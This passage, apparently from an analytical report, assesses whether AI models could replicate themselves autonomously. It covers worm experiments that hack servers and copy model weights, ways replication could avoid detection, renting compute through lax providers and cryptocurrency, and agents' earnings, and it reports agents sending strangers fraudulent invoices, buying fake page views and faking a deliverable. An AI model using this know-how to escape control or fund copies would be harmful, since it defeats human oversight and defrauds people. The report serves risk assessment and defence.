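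Retries were also important. A single attempt to take over a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. Attempts usually failed because the agent had the right idea but made a mistake in carrying it out. Other instances then tried the same machine until one succeeded, but after a week the agent had still not taken over about ten machines, which suggests that it was failing on them for the same reasons each time.

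The agent kept making errors when it set up its software on a new machine, so the researchers wrote tools that package the code, install what it needs and start the new instance. With these tools, the agent replicated onto 88% of the machines it had taken over. Palisade's agents had to do the installation without such tools, so their results are better evidence about whether an agent can complete this step by itself.

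The model's location is a larger qualification. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to run its model on captured machines that have suitable chips and to serve the other infected machines from there. In the week-long runs, however, the model ran on a shared pool of the researchers' own chips, because they had only 30 for all the parallel experiments. Those runs therefore produced instances and no copies. The team tested the missing step separately, on machines with chips attached, and the worm installed its model and launched a new instance in 22 of 32 attempts. (Critics object to an Anthropic study of October 2026 on similar grounds, because its controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).)

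Even in the intended design, most infected machines would not hold copies of the model. Only five of the 33 represented machines with the necessary chips, and the rest would have to send their queries to those five. This helps the worm spread, because it can use cheap devices, but also makes it easier to stop. If defenders cleaned all five machines and cut the network off from outside, the other instances would have no model to run on, even though the worm has, as Guan and colleagues emphasise, no single point of control.

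### Would it work outside the laboratory?

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, thinks Palisade's agents would have done much worse against a real company. He accepts that the experiment was probably the first of its kind. But he told The Guardian that such test environments are "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expects the outcome would look far less frightening on a network with even moderate monitoring. He also argues that the copying would be noticed, because each new copy would send about 100 gigabytes across the network.

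Air and colleagues anticipated both points in their paper. They concede that their targets lacked the firewalls, intrusion detection and other protections of real systems. They reply that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in, and that models' hacking skills are improving separately. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't refute O'Reilly's prediction, because a model still has to break into a server before it can install itself there.

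They also give reasons why replication would be hard to detect. Their agents moved the weights in several different ways and configured each copy differently, so defenders would have no fixed pattern to look for. Large model files are also common on machines built for AI work. Each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant found that organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

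The comparison with ten days is the weakest of these arguments. Mandiant's figure covers intrusions of all kinds, including quiet ones, and suddenly moving 119 gigabytes is likely to attract attention sooner. The point about AI machines is stronger, because a full copy needs a server with expensive chips, and the owners of such servers routinely load large model files. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, which would look even more ordinary. O'Reilly's objection is therefore strongest for a typical office network, where few machines could host a copy anyway.

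A design like the Toronto worm's avoids most of the large transfers because only machines with suitable chips receive the model. Defenders could still notice regular connections on unusual ports and the same login details appearing on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, so their prototype is weak evidence of how visible a determined attacker's version would be.

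Neither experiment included defenders who would close an account, rebuild a server or block an address after a failed attempt, so most failures only delayed the agent. Against competent defenders, the same agent might get only one or two tries at each machine.

### The missing links

Models have now broken into vulnerable servers, moved complete sets of weights to them, started the copies and had those copies repeat the process. The evidence for each of these steps is good, although the success rates apply only to the models and targets tested. The steps before and after these are much less certain.

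No agent in these experiments had to find suitable machines on the open internet. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main bottleneck for replication outside experiments, because few servers reachable from the internet have the necessary chips, and fewer still have weaknesses that current open-weight models can exploit. In the Toronto network, every machine was vulnerable and could be reached from every other, which the researchers describe as a worst case. An agent on a real network would waste much of its effort on machines it could not enter or use.

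The experiments do not show a leading closed model escaping with its own weights. Opus 4.6 can evidently install a large model on a captured server, but to copy itself it would have to get its own weights out of Anthropic's systems and then find hardware that can run them. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence considers the hardware alone prohibitive for now. He told Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself, given the resources it needs. The demonstrated danger therefore comes from small open-weight models.

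Researchers also have not shown that copies can survive for long. Palisade's chain lasted less than three hours before its researchers stopped it, and the Toronto worm ran for a week on a network with no antivirus software, no active firewall and nobody trying to remove it.

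## Can a model rent computers without a human sponsor?

An agent that cannot break into servers might rent them instead. Rented machines come with the right chips, but renting costs money and normally requires an account in somebody's name. The experiments at Fudan, Palisade and Toronto did not test whether an agent could rent machines, because the researchers provided them all.

The rent for a small model is modest, at roughly $66 a day per copy on a single chip in late 2026. A large model on eight chips costs about $530 a day. Opening and keeping an account is probably harder than paying the rent, though how hard depends a great deal on the provider.

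### What one copy costs

A copy needs enough chips to fit its weights in the chips' own memory. A model's size is its number of parameters, the individual numbers in the weights file. Each parameter takes two bytes at the precision common in training, and one byte or half a byte after compression, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Qwen3.5-122B stores 122 billion parameters in 119 gigabytes, or about one byte each. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to *NVIDIA H100 SXM rental price per hour* (2026) from gpu-cost.pages.dev, a small price tracker, so Palisade needed two to run that model.

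An eight-H100 server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. It can hold a model of 500 billion parameters at one byte each, a reasonable stand-in for a large open-weight model. Some open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more and would need heavier compression or a bigger server. Qwen3.6-27B needs about 27 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and fits easily on one H100.

The memory left over limits how many instances a copy can serve, since each running agent needs space for the text it is working on. If M is the server's total memory, W the size of the weights and k the working memory per agent, and the supporting software takes a tenth of the total, the number of instances is about

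(0.9M − W) / k.

A plausible value of k is five gigabytes per agent for agents that keep around 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in context, though k varies severalfold between models.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price per chip-hour at $2.74 for completed rentals from specialist GPU clouds, and at a median of $3.53 across advertised on-demand rates. The first index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so a new customer who wants one chip should expect to pay closer to $3.53.

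| | Small model, one H100 | Large model, eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, at one byte each | 27 billion | 500 billion |
| Instances at once | about 9 | about 15 |
| Cost per day at $2.74 | $66 | $526 |
| Cost per day at $3.53 | $85 | $678 |
| Cost per instance per day at $2.74, if fully used | $7 | $35 |

Compressing the large model to half a byte per parameter would free enough memory for about 65 instances and cut its cost per instance to about $8 a day, though each instance would run more slowly because they would share the same chips. These per-instance costs assume that a copy has useful work for all its instances. If only one is busy, the copy still pays the full rent.

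The same chips cost much more at some companies. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, an article for a computing marketplace, puts the range at about $2 to $12 an hour, with the large cloud companies at the top. Amazon's cloud service charges $47.757 an hour, or about $1,146 a day, for a prepaid eight-H100 server, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). Newer chips cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. The B200 is faster and has more memory, but an agent short of money would probably choose older hardware.

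Waiting for prices to fall would not have helped an agent this year. The composite H100 rental price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to about $2.80 by late 2025, and then stopped falling. Data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, show that rents since January have risen 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, a version with more memory. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand capacity as sold out across all chip types in early 2026, with existing customers unwilling to give theirs up. Such a shortage limits the growth of an AI population, even though nobody intends it to.

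### From the price to the contract

The lowest rates go to customers who commit for a long time and pay in advance. One-year H100 contracts cost about $2.35 an hour per chip in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and contracts of three months or more typically require a quarter of the money up front. A one-year contract for an eight-chip server would therefore require about $41,000 in advance. In China, SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) lists H200 servers on five-year contracts at 132,000 yuan a month, with two months' deposit and two months' rent due at the start. An agent with a few hundred dollars has to rent by the hour, which costs more and gives it less assurance that the machine will still be available the next week.

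Payment is a second obstacle. Banks and card companies run "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which tie an account to a real person or company, and an agent is neither. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent without a human sponsor would therefore depend on cryptocurrency, because whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, whatever their identity. It adds that some cloud services and some resellers of AI models already accept cryptocurrency, and that Google and others are developing ways for software to authorise payments itself.

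Qu and colleagues also write that nobody can disable such a wallet at the level of the underlying protocol. This protection is limited, because issuers of the main dollar-linked tokens can freeze balances, and a company that accepts cryptocurrency can still refuse a customer. Qu and colleagues themselves later propose freezing or seizing an agent's funds as a legal remedy.

Many cloud companies also limit what a new account may rent. The largest ones commonly let new customers rent few or no high-end chips until they ask for more and explain why. Abuse teams then watch for stolen cards, spam, attacks on other networks and unusual spending. This monitoring is probably better at catching a copy that commits crimes than one that does ordinary paid work, because many legitimate start-ups also rent servers to run language models all day.

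Large clouds tend to require the most from customers, smaller GPU clouds often require less, and marketplaces where independent owners rent out spare machines may require very little. The marketplaces are also among the cheapest providers, and one had the lowest H100 rate on the price tracker in June 2026, at $1.93 an hour. But their machines are less uniform, and on some contracts an owner can withdraw one at short notice, so an agent that rents there needs to recover well from interruptions.

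Identity checks do more to limit a growing population of copies than to stop a single escaped copy from finding somewhere to run. A later model or a human accomplice might pass the kind of check that the models AISI tested failed in 2025. But one verified identity gets one account with a limited number of chips, and a provider that discovers the fraud can close everything registered under that identity. A thousand copies would therefore need many identities or very lax providers.

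### What the law requires

US cloud companies apparently still have no general legal duty to identify their customers. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose one. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published a draft rule three years later, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to keep written programmes for identifying foreign customers. It would also have covered the use of that infrastructure to train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

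The draft seems to have stalled, though the Department of Commerce may not have abandoned it. The comment period closed in April 2024. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders behind the draft (Cahill, 2026, in *AI Legal Watch*). The revocation did not cancel the 2021 order, which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as the basis for KYC requirements. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a text collected in March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, written in 2026 by a company that sells identity checks, still treats the final rule as pending. Providers will have a year to comply once the rule is final.

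A different US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers "remote access", meaning the use of chips in somebody else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop foreign users from getting round chip export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

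The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. One copy of a large model running on eight of them would use about 1% of that. Being an agent doesn't by itself trigger the rule.

The licence requirement may still lead data centres to ask customers more questions. The threshold applies to the total computing power that all restricted companies receive, so a data centre with many unidentified small customers may be unable to show that it is below the limit. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted companies, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. This would help catch an agent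 only if the data centre checked its customers' answers.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau clearer authority.

The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* accepts identity checks for narrow purposes, such as early access to the most advanced systems, but argues that broad mandates would threaten privacy and discourage legitimate security research. It recommends first trying heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity. The threat to privacy is real, but penalties are a poor substitute for identity checks here. They might deter a person from launching a self-copying agent, but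 they would do little about an agent that nobody is directing.

### Agents that rent the model as well

An agent can avoid the cost of chips by copying only its prompt and code and renting the model through an API. Its files fit on an ordinary server that costs a few dollars a month. People who discuss AI safety online call such agents "personality self-replicators", because they copy the instructions and memories that make up their character but not the model's weights.

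For a lone agent, renting access to a model is cheaper than renting a chip to host its own weights. Qu and colleagues cite a reported running cost of about $1 an hour for the model MiniMax M2.5, or $24 a day. One H100 costs $66 a day whether one agent uses it or nine do. If the self-hosted model were as useful as MiniMax M2.5, three agents working continuously would save money by sharing a chip. A population of agents might well begin by renting its model and later have a financial reason to host its own.

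Until then, each agent has to send the model's provider a request every time it decides what to do next, so the provider can halt the population by closing the agents' accounts, if it can identify them. The provider monitors those requests, at least with software, and many accounts using nearly identical instructions would be a clue that one agent was spreading.

Agents could become harder to identify as they diverge. Each copy of the instructions can differ slightly from its parent, and natural selection would favor versions that attract less attention. However, most random changes to a working set of instructions probably make it worse, so many lineages would die out. Resellers also make identification harder. When thousands of customers use a developer's model through a reseller, the developer may see only the reseller's account, in which case the reseller has to find the agent.

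Some model providers have begun to check identities themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic started asking Claude users for government identification and a live selfie in "a few use cases", according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude*. Many users objected. ChatGPT and Gemini had no similar requirement for standard use at the time, so an agent that one company refused could have tried another. But as long as only a handful of companies offer models good enough for long independent work, they could share what they know and exclude the agent from most of the market.

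### What an open-weight model changes

Model providers have less control over an agent that runs on an open-weight model. At first the agent may still pay a company to run the model, but many companies can offer the same one, and each can close only its own accounts. Later the agent can rent chips and install the weights itself, so no model provider sees its requests. The company that rents out the server can still switch the server off, but it generally sees how hard the chips are working and how much data moves, not what the model writes.

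Qu and colleagues describe a series of levels of independence for AI agents. A first-level agent depends on a human sponsor for accounts and money. A second-level agent pays its own expenses but still depends on a particular host or an account that requires an identity, so closing that account can stop it however much money it has. A third-level agent avoids this weakness by running several instances in different places, and a fourth-level agent also revises its own code and methods when platforms change their defences. Qu and colleagues think all the necessary techniques exist in some form, but acknowledge that nobody has yet built a fully self-sovereign agent. They mention partial attempts, including Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet.

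Early versions may also have a human sponsor. The paper predicts that developers will prefer to profit from their agents, either by sharing a wallet with them or by taking part of the surplus. A developer who shares the wallet can halt the spread by withdrawing the money. Developers could not stop agents with their own wallets this way, but the paper predicts that some people would release them anyway, as an experiment.

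Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments can't fully prevent this, since an agent can spread across providers and countries. In their words, central control "affects prevalence, not existence". They are probably right that no set of checks will exclude every agent, but the number of copies depends on prevalence. If checks keep most agents on short rentals from a few lax providers, at higher prices and with frequent closures, each copy has to earn more in less time to pay for the next one.

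## Can a model earn more than its computers cost?

No trial outside a simulation has shown an AI agent earning more than it costs to run without substantial human help. Agents have run small shops that made a profit on their goods, and the best agents can in theory do enough freelance work to cover their running costs. But in the trials that counted both income and running costs, and left the agents to find their own customers, the best result documented is about 60 cents a day.

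Qu and colleagues write the condition for an agent to fund itself as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period. Its costs are for running the model, paid tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent whose expected revenue only just covers these costs can keep running, but it needs a surplus to pay for a second copy. For a small model on one rented H100, the server alone costs about $66 a day.

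Qu and colleagues complain that benchmarks seldom measure revenue and cost together, so most of the evidence covers only one side of the inequality.

### Shops with people behind them

In 2025, Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. The first version, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, was good at finding suppliers but lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Its report, *Project Vend*, concluded that the company "would not hire Claudius".

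The second phase went much better. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December, and the business had expanded to New York and London, according to Anthropic's follow-up report on *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic had switched to newer models and given the agent customer records, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

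A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Identical copies would have the same difficulty checking one another's work.

The profit in phase two was on goods, and Anthropic's report doesn't mention the cost of running the models. People also did a lot of the work. They approved every purchase, because Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself. They delivered the stock, filled the shelves and helped the agent out of disputes with customers. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who already knew about the shop.

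The business was also small. The chief executive agent set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and a minimum margin of 50%. Even if the shop had met that target at that margin, it would have made about $80 a day before paying for any computing, which is roughly the price of renting one H100 for a day.

Andon Labs, the company that built the shop's hardware and software, has put similar agents in charge of other machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven, in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. When one of these agents needs help with ordering or restocking, Andon Labs may provide it for a fee. Charging the fee improves the accounting because the human help then appears as a cost.

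Andon Labs also runs a simulated version called Vending-Bench 2. An agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is its final balance, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. In a related contest between three models, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

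That balance is about $30 per simulated day, less than half the rent for one H100, but the agent gets through a simulated year in much less than a real one and could run many machines at once. Comparing the balance with the cost of the run would be fairer. An unsigned web summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, reports that a run uses 60 to 100 million output tokens and that the agent's instructions price them at $100 per million. If those figures are right, a run would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at the simulation's own price. Opus 5's result would be a clear profit if the benchmark had already deducted that cost, and close to break-even if it had not.

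### Freelance work on paper

The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to what an escaped copy might sell, because the work is all digital. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a set of 240 paid projects that professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, video, 3D modelling and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The average project cost $632.60 and the median $200.

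The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out in 2025. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Nobody paid the agents, so these are not earnings. But the evaluators also published each agent's spending limit per project, which allows a rough calculation. If an agent received the human price for every project it passed and nothing for the rest, its expected income per attempt would be the pass rate times the price.

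| Model | Projects passed | Expected income at the mean price | Expected income at the median price | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $13 | $50 |

The evaluators chose limits that most attempts would not reach, so the agents usually spent less than the amounts in the last column. At the mean price, Opus 4.8 would have roughly broken even if it had used its whole budget every time, so it would probably have made money. At the median price, all three models would have needed to spend far less than their limits to break even.

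The calculation assumes that agents do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. There is some evidence for this, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index were no lower for projects that took people longer, and if anything were slightly higher.

That finding counts against a pessimistic argument about agents' earnings. *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that an agent's chance of success halves each time a task gets longer by h, the agent's 50% time horizon. A task of length t then needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average. A task five times as long as h would need 32 attempts, while a person would charge only five times as much as for a task of length h. An agent could therefore undercut people only on short jobs. The assumption fits software tasks fairly well, but not the Remote Labor Index.

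The calculation leaves out bigger problems. The agents in the index did not have to find a client, win the job against other bidders or collect the money. People supplied the brief, the files and a computer with more than 30 professional programs installed. The benchmark also excluded projects that require direct contact with the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly consider the tasks in this index and two others too self-contained to show that AI could take over whole jobs.

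An agent that does acceptable work on 15.8% of its projects sends unacceptable work to about five out of six clients. On a real platform, those clients would demand refunds and leave bad reviews, and the agent might soon lose its account. It could avoid this if it knew which of its results were good enough to send. But an AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built to replace its human judges passed 2.9 times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, and 2.3 times as many of Opus 4.8's. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake the picture of a 3D model it was supposed to build.

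### Agents that had to find customers

For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the research group Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Each agent had a Mac mini, a bank account with $300, an email address and an account with the payments company Stripe. Humans therefore handled identity and banking, which would be the hardest parts for an agent without a human sponsor.

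The agents made more than 27,000 tool calls, sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing except $5 that one of them paid itself. *KI-Agenten* (2026), from the German trade publication etailment, reports that using the models cost $2,833.35 and that another $359.80 was spent from the bank accounts. The models alone cost about $135 per agent per day.

The agents built working services quickly but could not sell them. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to fix companies' web pages, spent $58 on advertising and got one attempted $19 order, which the customer never paid for. Muse 1.2 built a CV service, ordered 6,000 fake page views when spam filters blocked its emails, and then did nothing for more than 50 hours.

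Three days is very little time to start any business, so the zero result is weak evidence. Bottleneck Labs' earlier trial, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, began with an existing iPhone app but lasted only 24 hours. The app went from 61 users to 66, with no new revenue and a loss of $447. However, an escaped copy would be under similar time pressure, since $300 pays for only four and a half days on a rented H100.

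A longer trial did produce some income. Masumori, Doi and colleagues in Japan ran six agents on a budget for about twelve weeks and treated running out of money as death. Their paper, *OpenLife* (2026), reports a "first self-earned external income". One agent's blog post, samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, gives figures that nobody seems to have checked. The $50 came from a single job, building a chatbot for an early client. The $2,370 is exactly 79 days at the agent's daily allowance of $30, so it may be the budget rather than measured spending.

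On those figures, the agent earned 63 cents a day and covered 2% of its costs. It was still running after 79 days only because somebody else paid the rest. The researchers also created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made software changes the agents requested. They say an agent cannot yet obtain an identity or a wallet on its own.

According to the blog post, the agent's other sources of income failed. One publishing platform banned the agent, another suspended it, and a marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids. So the agent had trouble both keeping accounts and finding customers, and both would be harder for an agent with no humans to open new accounts for it.

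A few other agents have earned more, but without a full account of their costs:

- Agents in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, made $200 selling their own merchandise while people could not write in their chat, according to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*.
- Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. This is about $29 a day, slightly more than the $24 it costs to run a cheap model such as MiniMax M2.5 around the clock.
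- In November 2026, a programmer claimed on X that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, told that its owner had died, opened a cryptocurrency wallet and won about $5 in online contests within 30 hours. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, a Korean news article, repeats the claim but does not verify it.

Some of this income depends on novelty. People may buy a T-shirt or an essay because an AI agent made it, but the thousandth agent to offer them will sell very little. A population of copies needs to sell work that customers would buy no matter who made it.

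The Automaton project, launched in February 2026, tried to build an AI agent that funds its own operation and replication. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, the agent pays its costs from a cryptocurrency wallet, stops if the wallet is empty, and uses any profit to create and fund a copy of itself. The project is evidence that people will deliberately build replicators meant to support themselves, but the article gives no earnings, so it isn't evidence that they can.

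### Unlawful income

Crime might pay a model better than freelance work. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid ransomware groups about $814 million that year, down from $1.25 billion in 2023.

These totals are a poor guide to what an agent could keep. Criminals have to pay accomplices, suppliers and money launderers out of what victims lose. Much of the fraud also depends on people who spend weeks gaining a victim's trust or who lend their bank accounts to move the money. The revenue isn't secure either, as the fall in ransom payments shows, because victims can refuse to pay and police can disrupt the groups that collect it.

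Bottleneck Labs found a small example by accident. When email providers blocked an agent based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. The researchers stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices, so nobody knows how many people would have paid. Even 3% of the total would have roughly covered three days of an average agent's model costs. However, payment companies often hold back a new merchant's first payouts, and angry recipients had already begun to complain.

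The most careful measurement of potential gains is a December 2025 Anthropic study of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. Its headline figure was $4.6 million, the simulated value of attacks that AI models devised against contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. This demonstrates skill, but the money in those contracts had already been stolen.

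A second part of the study is more relevant to income. The researchers had models examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. The models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a simulated surplus of $218.

That surplus is very small, and it excludes the cost of turning stolen cryptocurrency into money an agent can spend. Exchanges and token issuers can also freeze funds that they trace to a theft. The surplus may not be repeatable, because a thief can empty a contract only once and then has to find a different flaw. Models have improved a lot since then, which would raise the gains, but contract owners can use the same models to find the flaws first.

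### Why a surplus might not last

Suppose a freely available model could earn $100 a day on a server that rents for $66. Anybody can download the same model and rent the same kind of server, so lawful companies could make the same profit. As more of them did, they would undercut one another, and the price of the work would fall towards the cost of the computing. They would also compete for chips, which would push up server rents. An escaped copy selling the same work would lose its profit too.

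An escaped copy would probably stop making a profit sooner than a company would, because its costs are likely to be higher. A company can rent computers for less by signing long contracts, and it can build a reputation and win large clients. If prices settle where such companies just break even, an escaped copy would lose money on every job.

Lawful companies have some costs that a copy avoids, mainly wages and taxes. These savings could outweigh the copy's higher rent for computers, especially if the companies employ people to check the model's work. But clients pay partly for that checking, so the copy would probably have to charge less.

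Recent data from Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, loosely fit the argument. In early 2026 the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production was 90% higher than a year before, while the average payment per contract was 13% lower, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Revenue from basic AI work fell by 28%. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang studied 2.3 million Upwork contracts and found that in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, a freelancer's education, experience and ratings had become worse predictors of who gets hired, while the hourly rate had become a better one.

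A 13% fall leaves prices far above the cost of computing, and not all the evidence shows a decline. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both findings can be true if clients pay less for simple work and more for people who can manage a complicated project with AI. An unsupervised copy would mostly sell the simple work.

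The competition argument has several weak points, and the most important is crime. Lawful companies won't drive down the profits of fraud. Human criminals can use the same open-weight models, so some competition would remain, but they risk prison and expect to earn enough to make that worthwhile. A copy risks only being shut down, so it could continue at profits too low to tempt a person. However, victims and the police respond to crime in ways they don't respond to cheap freelance work.

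The argument also doesn't fully apply to copies on stolen computers. They pay no rent, so they could profit at prices that only just cover a lawful company's costs. But they would also need money less, because they could steal more computers instead of renting them.

Timing could also help a copy. When a new model or a new use for one appears, the first sellers do well until competitors drive prices down. A population of copies that multiplied quickly might grow a good deal in a few months of high prices. But it would have no obvious head start, since thousands of companies would have access to the same model on the same day.

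The argument is weakest for a stolen closed model. When only the developer has the weights, lawful competitors have to rent the model at the developer's price, which can stay well above the cost of the chips. A copy with stolen weights would pay only for the chips and could sell the same work for less. So the models best placed to keep earning more than their computers cost are also those with the hardest weights to obtain and the most expensive hardware needs.

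Nobody has yet shown a copy of a model earning more than it costs to run outside a simulation. Project Vend's shops needed human labour to make a profit, and their computing costs were not published. The agents that had to find their own customers fell far short of covering their computing costs. The Remote Labor Index suggests that work quality may soon stop being the main obstacle for the best closed models. But an agent without a sponsor would still have to win clients and keep its accounts, and no trial has shown one doing either reliably.

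## How fast could a population that pays its own way grow?

No AI agent outside a simulation has yet covered its running costs without substantial human help, so on present evidence a population of copies that had to pay its own way would not grow at all. If each copy earned 10% to 50% more than its rent, the population would double in between ten days and seven months, ignoring any copies that people shut down. Any such estimate depends on the assumed income, and small changes in that income make a large difference.

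### The growth formula

Suppose a copy earns e dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run. Setting up another copy takes start-up capital of K dollars, which covers deposits, rent in advance and failed attempts. If the population spends its whole surplus on new copies, each copy pays for (e − c)/K new ones a day. Meanwhile, people find and shut down a share d of the copies each day. The net growth rate is

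g = (e − c)/K − d,

and the population doubles every ln 2 / g days, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

In an invented example, a copy runs on eight GPUs that rent for $2 an hour each, or $384 a day in total. It earns $500 a day, and a new copy needs $3,000 of start-up capital. The surplus of $116 a day lets the population grow by 3.9% a day and double every 18 days. At that pace, one copy becomes a thousand in about six months.

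If people shut down 2% of the copies each day, the doubling time rises to 37 days. At 4% a day, the population shrinks, but it takes about 17 months to halve. To eliminate it sooner, defenders would have to remove copies much faster than the population could replace them.

Qu and colleagues expect some developers to take part of their agents' surplus, which would slow growth. If the developer in the example took half, the doubling time would rise from 18 days to 36, and removing 2% of the copies a day would be enough to shrink the population.

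The growth rate is the same for any size of server if profit and start-up capital stay in the same proportion to rent. The copy in the example earns 30% more than its rent, and its start-up capital equals about eight days' rent. A population of small models, each on a single chip rented for $66 a day, would grow equally fast if each copy earned $86 a day and needed about $516 to start a new one.

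### Income matters more than start-up capital

The table gives the doubling time in days at a constant rent of $384 a day. The first figure assumes no copies are removed, and the figure in brackets assumes 2% are removed daily.

| Income per day | K = $1,000 | K = $3,000 | K = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 43 (shrinks) | 130 (shrinks) | 433 (shrinks) |
| $500 | 6 (7) | 18 (37) | 60 (shrinks) |
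| $600 | 3.2 (3.5) | 10 (13) | 32 (433) |
| $1,000 | 1.1 (1.2) | 3.4 (3.7) | 11 (17) |

If no copies are removed, the doubling time is proportional to K, the cost of starting a copy, so halving K halves the doubling time. Income has a stronger effect when margins are thin. Raising income by 25%, from $400 to $500 a day, increases the daily surplus about seven times, from $16 to $116.

The start-up capital for each copy depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. If one attempt to open an account and install a copy costs $1,000 and one attempt in four succeeds, each new copy costs $4,000 on average. An agent that learned to succeed half the time would cut that to $2,000 without earning more. Stricter identity checks raise the cost, because more attempts fail and each failure may use up a false identity that the agent paid for.

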